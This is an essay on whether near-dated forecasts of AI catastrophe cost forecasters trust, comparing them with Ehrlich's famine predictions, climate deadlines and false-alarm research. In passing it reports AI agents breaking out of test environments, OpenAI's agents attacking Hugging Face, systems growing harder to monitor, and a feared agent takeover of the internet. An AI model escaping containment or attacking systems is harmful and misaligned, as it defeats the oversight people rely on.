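Public bets make exaggeration cost money. AI Futures Project's *About Us* offered to bet with people who disputed its forecasts, and promised $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the group's mind on an important forecast. One skeptic of short timelines has offered to bet up to $10,000. These sums are small next to a grant of several million dollars, so an organization that profited from near dates could afford to lose them, though losing in public might hurt it more than the payment.

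Bets on catastrophe have an extra problem, because nobody can collect if everyone is dead. The usual solution is for the skeptic to pay first. Suppose a skeptic gives a forecaster $100 now, and the forecaster must repay $200 in three years if the catastrophe hasn't happened. If the forecaster can earn 7% a year on the $100, it grows to about $123, so the deal breaks even at a 39% chance of catastrophe rather than the 50% the terms seem to imply. Over ten years, the same terms would favor any forecaster who put the chance above about 2%. Accepting a long bet of this kind can therefore show much less confidence in the forecast than it seems to.

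### Deciding in advance when to reconsider

*AI Risk timelines* (2026) argues that since AGI could kill everyone, people should treat the year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median, as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. The paper puts that year at 2026. For the invented forecaster whose median is the end of 2032, the 10% date would be about the end of February 2028.

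Planning for a 10% chance of AGI is sensible, since governments prepare for floods that are much less likely. But a 10% forecast makes it hard to hold forecasters to account. If the number is right, the date will pass without AGI nine times out of ten, so each miss is almost no evidence against the forecaster. 2026 is nearly over, and if it ends without AGI, a 10% forecast for the year will get a Brier score of only 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A group could announce a 10% chance every January for ten years, be right about the odds each time, and still have a 35% chance of seeing no AGI in that period, in which case much of the public would hear ten false alarms.

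A commenter on the proposal also objected that the forecasts behind the 10% used a poor definition of AGI, because a company could train one system to pass a math exam and play Montezuma's Revenge without making it able to do much else. The proposer replied that combining such different tasks was meant to require a general system, but agreed that the ability to do AI research as well as the leading companies' staff would be more relevant. Publishing the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for that ability would give people a reason to prepare and a forecast they could score. In another discussion, someone suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That statement is almost as short as a single date and much harder to misread.

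*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from mid-2025, asks people worried about AI to agree to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". The writer thought that the community around LessWrong had spent about two decades frightening people into giving money, recruiting others or joining the research, and that the danger always seemed to be increasing. The post compares agreeing on a date now to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance because they don't trust themselves to sell a share later if its price falls to a set level. Tetlock's experts changed their views so little after losing their own bets that committing in advance seems wise.

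The writer attributed the fear to many people in the community projecting early childhood pain onto the world. That explanation is speculative and would be very hard to test, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The proposal's main weakness is that "basically like it does today" has no definition, as the writer admitted. The writer also foresaw that if the disaster in *AI 2027* didn't happen, people could excuse the forecast by saying that the warning had prevented it.

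A commenter objected that 2028 was the wrong year. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2027 would not surprise them. Someone else replied that an uneventful 2027 would still discredit whatever process had made the earliest forecasts the most famous. Both points were reasonable in 2025, but the November 2026 forecasts have made January 2028 a much better checkpoint.

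Suppose a donor trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a Superhuman AI Researcher an 8% chance of arriving in 2027, and the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the donor's confidence in the first forecaster falls from 50% to 49%. If the first had said 60%, the donor's confidence would fall to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30%. Donors should therefore put a good deal less trust in the next date from people who now call 2027 likely if they miss this one, though the miss would not refute them.

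Organizations could also tie their actions to the same checkpoint. A training program could promise to stop telling applicants that time is short if no company has an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, and a funder could promise to restore grants for slower work under the same condition. The promise has to name an action, because an organization that promises only to reconsider can keep its promise without changing anything.

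The November forecast applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is reasonable, since Lifland and colleagues are asking for such a slowdown. But if companies hold back slightly in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecasters could say, like some of Tetlock's experts, that their conditions were never met. They could prevent this argument by stating now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast and naming someone outside the group to decide whether it had happened.

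## Deadlines in population and climate campaigns

If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, donors may lose trust in the people who said one was likely, or they may hardly notice. Campaigners against population growth and global warming also put dates on their warnings, and some of those dates passed long ago. Paul Ehrlich, the best-known forecaster of mass famine, was badly wrong, yet environmentalists kept honoring him for decades, even as his opponents cited his mistake.

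### *The Population Bomb*

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*. He wrote that there were too many people to feed and that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that he and his wife, Anne, wrote the first draft in about three weeks. David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had asked for a book quickly because he hoped to influence that year's presidential election. The Ehrlichs wanted to call it *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but Brower and the publisher found that ponderous. Ehrlich later said he had hated the new title but admitted that it "worked".

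The near date alone did not sell the book. No major newspaper reviewed it for four months, and it became a best seller only after Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* in February 1970, where he was witty and blunt. By 1971 it had gone through 20 reprints, The Conversation reports. Ehrlich also became the first president of Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group in Washington.

He complained that critics quoted his "scenarios" as predictions. He did tell readers that the scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions", but his opening lines had no such qualification, and he was bolder elsewhere. In 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. Retro Report lists further forecasts, including those about Americans and England in this table:

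| What Ehrlich said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s | Famines killed four to five million |
| 65 million of them would be Americans | The United States had no famine |
| The world's death rate would rise substantially | It fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 |
| Nobody he had met who knew the situation expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971 | India's food supply improved so quickly that he cut the sentence from the 1971 edition |
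| "The end" would come by about 1985 | The population kept growing, and food per person rose |
| England had an even chance of not existing in 2000 | England still existed |

The figure of four to five million comes from the economist Stephen Devereux, and war caused most of those deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) attributes 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh in 1974 to floods, the aftermath of civil war and a cut in American food aid, and 1.2 million in Cambodia to Khmer Rouge policies. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast was at least 40 times too high. In 2009 he suggested that hunger had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968. That is a broader measure than famine deaths, but his estimate is still only 50 to 75 million a decade.

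Famine later became rarer still. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* cites figures from the research site Our World in Data showing that famines commonly killed more than 10 million people a decade in the first half of the 20th century and now kill one or two million.

Ehrlich called the fall in hunger a temporary reprieve, much as Tetlock's experts said that only their timing was wrong. The Ehrlichs also argued that warnings like theirs had led people to prevent the disaster. But the step they most wanted was an end to population growth, and the world's population has more than doubled since 1968. People are eating better largely because farmers adopted improved seeds, fertilizers and irrigation, and plant breeders had begun developing those seeds long before the book came out.

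### The wager with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon expected technology and markets to overcome shortages. The Independent Institute recounts that in 1980 he asked how often a prophet has to be wrong before people stop believing him. That year he also challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials.

Ehrlich and his colleagues chose five metals they expected to become more expensive: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each on September 29, 1980. If the $1,000 basket cost more ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58% of its value in real terms. He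 enclosed a sheet of metal prices and no note, as Weeks reports in *The Bet*, a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book about the wager.

Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets by a wide margin. In a later version of their paper, they put Simon's share of the wins at about 38%. Simon's win is therefore weak evidence about whether population growth makes metals scarce, and no evidence about famine, which the bet did not cover.

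Simon offered to bet again for $20,000. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 different bets, including that the world would get warmer and that cropland per person would shrink. Simon refused the bets, 11 of which he would have lost. He wanted to bet on how well people lived, and most of the 15 trends measured that only indirectly. He said their offer was like asking someone who had predicted better results at the next Olympics to bet on the condition of the track.

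### What the failed forecast cost

Losing the bet did Ehrlich little harm among people who already admired him. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* reports that the Ehrlichs won many prestigious prizes in the 1990s, worth more than a million dollars. Simon's salary, already below average for an academic, didn't keep up with inflation. Simon complained that 25 years of failed prophecy had only increased the doomsayers' influence. But Ehrlich had also done groundbreaking research on how butterflies and plants evolve together, so the prizes don't prove that nobody minded the forecasts. Zero Population Growth's income and membership in the 1980s would better show how the missed date affected the campaign.

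Ehrlich's opponents used the failure against him. After the bet, a long article in the *New York Times* magazine cast Simon as the hero and Ehrlich as the villain. Deseret News (2026) returned to the 1968 forecast within a week of Ehrlich's death in March 2026, accusing him of "dispensing with scientific circumspection" and comparing his book to the catastrophic books of today. But the political division was older than the bet's result. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Bet*, Jimmy Carter's administration leaned toward Ehrlich's view, while Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, nine years before the bet was decided, preferred Simon's.

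Specialists seem to share the concern behind the forecast but no longer accept the forecast itself. In 20 years of reporting on agriculture, a journalist writing in Smithsonian magazine had met many researchers who worried about feeding the world without wrecking the environment, but could not recall one who thought failure was even probable.

The alarm over population did serious harm to people who had no say in it. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Indian states required people to be sterilized to get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay raise, and doctors sterilized more than eight million people in 1975 alone. China's one-child policy led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. In Egypt, South Korea and several other countries, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive devices they inserted into women.

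Ehrlich is only partly responsible for this. He supported sterilization and wanted the United States to press other governments to run vasectomy campaigns, but he did not call for brutality. The World Bank and United Nations agencies also promoted population control. The fear of overpopulation was older than his book, and he had picked it up from a 1948 bestseller, *Road to Survival*. Nobody can say how many of the sterilizations would have happened without him.

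A near date, however, makes slow measures harder to defend. Voluntary family planning takes decades to slow a country's population growth, so it seems useless if famine is expected within ten years. In *Famine 1975!*, published in 1967, the brothers William and Paul Paddock proposed that the United States send food only to countries it could still save. Ehrlich praised their courage and put India among the countries that should get nothing. India's food supply improved within a few years, so if the United States had followed this advice, it would have let people starve because of a mistaken date.

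### How 2030 became "twelve years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a special report on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN." Protesters shortened this to twelve years to save the planet.

The IPCC mentioned 2030 in two findings in the headline statements of *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018). The first was that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Twelve years was therefore the early end of a range of 12 to 34 years. The second was that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

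*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the date when warming might reach 1.5°C, while *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (Wagner and Samaras) traces it to the emissions cut. People who repeated the slogan rarely said which they meant, so listeners could take it as the date of a catastrophe or the last date for preventing one.

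The physicist Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, said both readings were wrong. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) explained that the world had warmed by about 1°C and was warming by a little over 0.2°C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2040. If the true figures were 1.2°C and 0.25°C a decade, which was also possible, the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. But even in that case, he wrote, most of the teenagers on strike would notice no Armageddon in 2030, and he asked what they would think then.

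Governments also could not wait 12 years to act, because halving emissions by 2030 meant starting cuts at once. Even halving them would give only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Later cuts would still be worthwhile if the target were missed, because each extra half degree does more damage. In the IPCC's scenarios for 2°C, emissions fell by about 25% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070. Allen preferred to describe delay as a growing bill. At £200 a tonne, removing a year's emissions of 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air would cost £8 trillion.

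Climate scientists can justify a date much better than AI forecasters can. Peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so scientists can estimate how much more the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature. If this "carbon budget" were 480 billion tonnes, emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year would exhaust it in 12 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the budget would last 24 years, and warming would then stop near the limit.

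Scientists measure emissions and temperature every year. AI forecasters extrapolate from test scores, computing power and the speed of research, and they disagree about which of these matter and how much of each AGI would require. If the deadline in a climate slogan passes, campaigners can still point to the temperature record. An AI safety group would have to rely on arguments that many people already doubt if AGI did not arrive by the date it had predicted.

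### Arguments for and against a climate deadline

Asayama and colleagues thought the slogan could backfire even though the danger was real. They expected politicians facing a deadline to look for ways to extend it, such as letting temperatures pass 1.5°C on the promise of bringing them down later. Another way is solar geoengineering, which reflects some sunlight back into space. This could stop warming quickly without any cut in emissions, but somebody would later have to remove the carbon dioxide or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely.

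Asayama and colleagues also worried that people might use an emergency to justify measures such as authoritarian government. They argued that a countdown draws attention to whether a policy meets its numerical target, and away from whether it is fair or will last. If 2030 came without a visible disaster, people might dismiss climate scientists' later warnings as false alarms. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline slogan openly, because its silence looked like agreement. Their article is a commentary without data on how people respond to deadlines, so its claims about public reaction are predictions that others would have to test.

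Defenders of the deadline mostly conceded the scientific objections to it. Wagner and Samaras called the 12 years "entirely wrong, and oh so right". They agreed that the world would not end in 2030, but thought a decade was about the right planning period, short enough to focus attention and long enough to change a country's infrastructure. A car sold in 2020 might still be on the road in 2040, and power plants last much longer, so a government that wants lower emissions in the 2030s has to act well before then. This is a good reason to set a target for 2030, but it doesn't require claiming that the planet is lost if the world misses it.

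Asayama and colleagues credit the 12-year headlines with sparking calls for radical action, and they list the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the US Green New Deal proposal and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Allen (2021), in *COP26*, told school strikers that they seemed to have made more impact in a couple of years than he had in three decades, although he had criticized their slogan. But Greta Thunberg, who inspired the strikes, began hers in August 2018, two months before the IPCC published its report. The strikes might have spread without the 12-year deadline, and growth in campaign groups' membership or income after 2018 would not show how much the deadline contributed.

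### Climate deadlines that have passed

The 2030 deadline followed an earlier one, 2020. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that if emissions were still rising or even level after 2020, the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" By then many campaigners were already using 2030 as their deadline.

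The two dates can be consistent, because emissions have to peak before they can halve. But someone who heard in 2017 that there were three years left, and in 2018 that there were twelve, could easily conclude that campaigners kept moving the deadline. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to warn about nuclear war, avoids this problem. As *Threshold, budget and deadline* explains, its hands have no literal meaning and the *Bulletin* resets them every year, so events can't prove the clock right or wrong.

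Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, collected 79 climate warnings by public figures from internet searches and other online sources. By the end of 2020, the dates given in 48 of them (61%) had passed without the predicted apocalypse. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because it depends mainly on how old the warnings were and how far ahead their dates were, and because an internet search will turn up the most quotable ones. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, also point out that people can only observe failed forecasts of an apocalypse, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

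Their more useful finding is that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, so the public is more likely to come across a flat prediction from a non-scientist. If that prediction fails, people may blame climate scientists who never made it.

### Experiments on climate deadlines

The communication researcher Patrice Kohl and her colleagues tested whether the 12-year message makes people despair, as its critics expected, on more than 1,000 members of an online panel, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. People who read a news article containing the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat than a control group did, and were more supportive of making it a government priority. They were also more confident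 that they and others could do something about it. An article that refuted the deadline raised this confidence too, so campaigners may be able to correct the date without making people feel helpless.

Support for particular policies is harder to move. In a survey of 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States, Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021) found what their title states: *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*. The two results are compatible, because people give up nothing by saying that the government should give climate change priority, whereas a climate policy may mean higher prices or a ban on something they like.

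Urgent appeals may also work without a deadline. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports that, in message tests across 23 countries, an appeal to protect future generations raised strong support for government action by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for a message about holding polluters accountable. The appeal to future generations, which sets no date that a campaign could miss, was the most effective message in every country.

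Researchers found that a threat feels closer when people are told the time left ("water shortages within 20 years") instead of the date ("water shortages by 2046"), according to King's College London. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports that the time-left wording brought 25% more engagement with an article in one test. In another, it made people more likely to give money to protect an endangered species. Both wordings gave the same predicted date, so campaigners can make a threat feel more urgent without exaggerating how soon it will arrive.

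"Twelve years" is the more effective wording, but it soon goes out of date. Wagner and Samaras pointed out in September 2019 that it should already be 11. Someone who remembers the slogan ten years later may not remember when the count began.

These experiments measured how people respond to a future deadline. They could not measure how trust changes after the deadline passes, which probably depends on the audience.

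Opponents of climate policy already have little trust in the climate movement, so their mockery harms it only if it persuades other people. Allen wrote that when scientists criticize environmental slogans, "a dwindling band of the usual suspects" uses their words to dismiss the whole issue. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) cites a similar warning from *Scientific American* that skeptics would use the 12-year deadline against climate science if the world got close to 2030 reasonably safe. This puts scientists in an awkward position, because opponents can quote them if they correct a slogan and can point to a failed prediction later if they don't.

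Supporters are more likely to suffer from the fear than to lose their trust. The 11-year-old daughter of one of Allen's colleagues came home in tears after hearing that civilization might not last long enough for her to have children. Ehrlich's prizes suggest that committed supporters can forgive even a very large error, though the prizes don't show how many people quietly left the population movement.

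The undecided matter most to a campaign that needs a majority, and the evidence about them is the weakest. Asayama and colleagues thought that deadlines would move mainly people who were already worried and would alienate others. Kohl's experiment found a positive effect on average, but that doesn't show how the undecided reacted. Surveys of trust in climate scientists can't isolate the effect of a missed date, because trust also changes with party politics and the news. The 2020 deadline was a particularly poor test because it passed during a pandemic. October 2030 could be a better one if researchers start asking undecided people now how much they trust climate scientists. They could then ask the same people again in 2031, and also ask whether they remember the slogan.

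## What a missed date does to trust

A forecaster who misses a date should lose some trust, but how much depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist. When a reliable forecaster gives something a 30% chance, it happens 30% of the time. Events that an alarmist predicts happen only 5% of the time, whatever probability the alarmist gives them.

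Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable and a 50% chance that the forecaster is an alarmist whose predictions fail 95% of the time. A reliable forecaster's 30% predictions fail 70% of the time, so after one fails, the listener's trust should fall from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%. A reliable forecaster's 90% predictions fail only 10% of the time, so after one of those fails, trust should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%.

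| Stated chance | Trust if the event does not happen | Trust if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance risks little trust and may gain a lot. A forecaster who says 90% instead gains only nine more points of trust if the event happens, and loses over 30 more if it doesn't. Trust also falls with repeated misses, and should drop to 29% if three unrelated 30% forecasts all fail.

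All this assumes the listener heard the probability. If a forecaster says 30% and a headline gives only the year, a reader may take it to mean something like 90%, and will then lose as much trust when the year passes as if the forecaster had said 90%. The median forecasts behind *AI 2027* were later than 2027, but this protected its creators' credibility only with people who read past the title.

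### False alarms about storms and an earthquake

Few people do this arithmetic, so their responses to real false alarms are a better guide. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the economist Kevin Simmons argues for reducing false alarms even though forecasters may then miss more storms or give less notice. He and Dan Sutter had analyzed tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They expected 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries where an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of its warnings that were false) was one standard deviation higher. Casualty records don't show whether people had stopped taking shelter, though that is the obvious explanation.

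For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. Yet a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were, so they can't simply have been keeping count. Residents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some counted any weather that differed from the forecast, while others considered only whether their own property had been at risk.

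*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, they thought 39% of local warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were those who thought the alerts were accurate, perhaps because both groups paid more attention to warnings. People mostly felt relief and gratitude when a warning turned out to be false. However, the survey could have missed a modest effect because so many counties had false-alarm rates near 100%. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

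Evacuations are a closer comparison to a career change or a large gift, because they demand more of people than a few minutes of sheltering at home. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people off the coast for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews with 271 people, conducted outside shops in two South Carolina resorts less than two weeks after Fran. About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Evacuation rose despite the first false alarm, but Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left for it if Bertha had never threatened them.

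When asked about the next hurricane, 21% of respondents said they would stay. Most of them thought their homes were safe or had to work, and only a few complained that officials had issued too many false alarms. Of the 48% who said their decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than one in fifty mentioned an order from the governor or local officials. Respondents considered the Weather Channel more reliable than the governor's office. Dow concluded that false alarms had barely affected evacuation but had significantly reduced officials' credibility. The second conclusion is less certain because nobody had interviewed the same people before Bertha.

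If AI warnings work the same way, a missed date could leave the public as worried about AI as before but less willing to listen to the organization that gave the date. That would matter a great deal to a group that depends on donations, because supporters who are still worried could give their money to another group.

A 1990 earthquake forecast also resembles the AI case because someone was selling it. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a theory about tides, gave a 50-50 chance of a major earthquake on December 3 in the New Madrid seismic zone, around southeastern Missouri. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, reproduces a newspaper advertisement offering a 100-minute video and a report for $99. No major earthquake struck that day. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* nevertheless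 credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

Much of the blame fell on a scientist named Stewart, who had defended the forecast. The Southeast Missourian's *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast* argued that the episode had hurt Stewart, his earthquake center and his university. The writer also doubted that people would keep up their preparations, and asked when they could throw out their bottled water. A serious AI researcher who endorses someone else's date runs the same risk as Stewart.

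Other people's trust may not change, or may even rise. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, followed public reactions to news coverage of an earthquake prediction. Some people came to find the coverage less believable, some found it more so, and the rest did not change their minds. These opposite changes could cancel out in an average for the whole public.

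Everyone in these studies already knew that tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes kill. Nobody has seen AI destroy a civilization, so if the first few warnings a listener hears are false, there is no past disaster to keep the threat credible. A missed date may therefore damage trust in an AI safety group more than the studies suggest.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In 2023, after many prominent AI scientists and company heads had signed public warnings, a researcher in the field worried on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". The researcher thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, but that the public was hearing a much nearer date.

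The post imagined 2028 arriving without a catastrophe. By then people would have enjoyed many of AI's benefits and suffered some of its ordinary harms, and the fuss of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations by speaking up would be embarrassed. The real danger might be just beginning, and those politicians would be harder to persuade again. The researcher wanted advocates to say plainly that the date was unknown and quite possibly more than a decade away, and that work had to start early because it would take a long time.

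Someone replied that if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The researcher called this a strong counterargument. A third participant disagreed, expecting that the more useful and harmless AI seemed, the more people would accuse the "doomers" of having held back something wonderful.

Events up to December 2026 support the reply. AI has solved decades-old mathematical problems, and agents have broken out of test environments, so the subject looks more serious than it did in 2023. But both sides were describing a world in which the danger takes more than ten years to arrive, and seven of those ten years remain.

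Critics also make the broader accusation that people greet every new technology with talk of doom. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once expected trains and electricity to end the world. If this were true, listeners should start with a probability well below 50% that a warning about AI is reliable. If they started at 10%, a 30% forecast that came true would raise their trust only to 40%, instead of the 86% in the table above.

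Around the start of 2025, another forum essay checked the history:

- **Trains:** Victorian doctors feared that the speed and shaking would drive passengers insane, but the writer found nobody who expected the end of the world.
- **Electricity:** People were afraid of electrocution, with good reason, since overhead wires in New York had killed several workers.
- **The Large Hadron Collider:** A few members of the public thought the particle accelerator would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists with the relevant expertise agreed that it was safe.
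- **The Y2K bug:** Computers that stored years as two digits were expected to fail in 2000. Programmers had spent years fixing the problem, which is why so little happened.

On this evidence, Guo is wrong about trains and electricity. The writer's main point was that experts in earlier scares either didn't share a fear of extinction or reassured the public, whereas many leading AI researchers are worried themselves. But the search was quick and informal, relied partly on an AI model, and would have missed alarms that nobody had written about online. The writer was also already convinced that AI was dangerous.

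Y2K shows that a warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it, but forecasters can use the same excuse whenever nothing happens. Y2K programmers could show the code they had repaired. An AI safety group that claimed to have prevented a catastrophe in 2027 would need comparable evidence, such as a company's decision not to build a dangerous system.

Edison's campaign against alternating current fits the critics' argument about motives better. He had invested heavily in the rival system when he warned the public that alternating current was deadly. The writer pointed out that AI companies, by contrast, are warning people about their own products.

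The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe by AI safety advocates that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of the writer's followers shared the writer's views, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist. The search did turn up proposals that look bad in hindsight. One nonprofit had suggested strict rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, when companies had already released larger models without disaster. Asking for a precaution is different from predicting a catastrophe, but opponents don't always make that distinction.

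The writer conceded that it would be fair to say the AI safety community had cried wolf if AI capable of taking control from humanity had not appeared within ten years. Advocates rarely make such a concession, and this one can be checked around 2035.

### The backlash of late 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared to a "PhD-level expert" in everything. The model set records on several tests, but many users found it disappointing, and technical faults spoiled the launch. David Sacks said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was harmful and had been "effectively proven wrong".

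No dated forecast of AGI from a leading safety group had expired. Even in *AI 2027*, AI did not automate programming until the start of 2027. One disappointing product was only weak evidence against short timelines. Suppose a flagship model has a 40% chance of disappointing people if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it is far away. After a disappointment, someone who began with even odds should lower their probability of near AGI from 50% to 40%. The disappointment would disprove short timelines only if it were almost impossible when AGI was near.

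Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* nevertheless described "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". But Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which MIT Technology Review published in December 2025, drew on interviews with twenty people who studied or campaigned for AI safety. They remained committed to the cause, although most said their timelines had become slightly longer. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

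Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Much of his own argument doesn't depend on imminence, but other advocates had recently made it sound essential. According to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI said in the same summer that "We've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that humanity was two years from something "we could lose control over". Someone who had heard them in August could reasonably suspect Russell of changing the subject when he replied in December.

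Helen Toner gave a better answer when she said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be enormously important and that many people should be working on it. The 30-year window limits the claim, and a missed date in 2027 would hardly affect it. But it gives donors much less reason to hurry, so an organization can't use Toner's argument to defend its credibility and then return to a near date when it needs money.

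The critics had relied on mood as much as the advocates had. At the start of 2026, a writer for The Argument reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done. Within months, forecasters were moving their dates earlier again.

Large funders kept giving to the safety movement after the backlash. MIRI received its $10 million gift soon afterward, and Coefficient Giving greatly increased its grants in 2026. These donations are weak evidence about public trust, since large funders have their own forecasts and their wealth had grown with the AI industry. Giving by MIRI's smaller donors would be better evidence, but MIRI had no recent fundraiser to compare with the one in December 2025, so nobody knows how many more people would have given without the backlash.

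Public attention returned suddenly in September 2026. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) begins with a September 3 press conference at which OpenAI admitted that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor. Moments later, its president introduced a new model, Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then called for slower development, which would have been hard to imagine a year earlier.

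The movement's political standing improved much less. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China, and Congress had made little progress on bills to regulate AI. The warnings had persuaded company heads but not yet the government, which would have to enforce a slowdown.

People were responding mainly to what AI systems had done that summer, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and to insiders who seemed frightened. The advocates' record on dates appears to have neither helped nor hurt them much. That is encouraging for organizations that expect to miss some dates, but the advocates were also lucky that their critics declared victory only a few months before AI made rapid progress again. If AI had stalled from 2025 to 2030, the movement might have spent those years responding to Sacks's criticism.

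The September alarm also produced new dates. Dario Amodei wrote that he was worried that "in 6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He gave no probability. If September 2027 passes and the internet is still working normally, many people will remember the timeframe but forget that he was describing a possibility.

### Do near dates attract investors?

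Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. A person who hears that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may decide to invest in it, and how soon they expect that to happen greatly affects how much they will pay. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about $58 today for a stake that will be worth $100 in three years, but only about $6.50 if it will take 15 years to reach that value.

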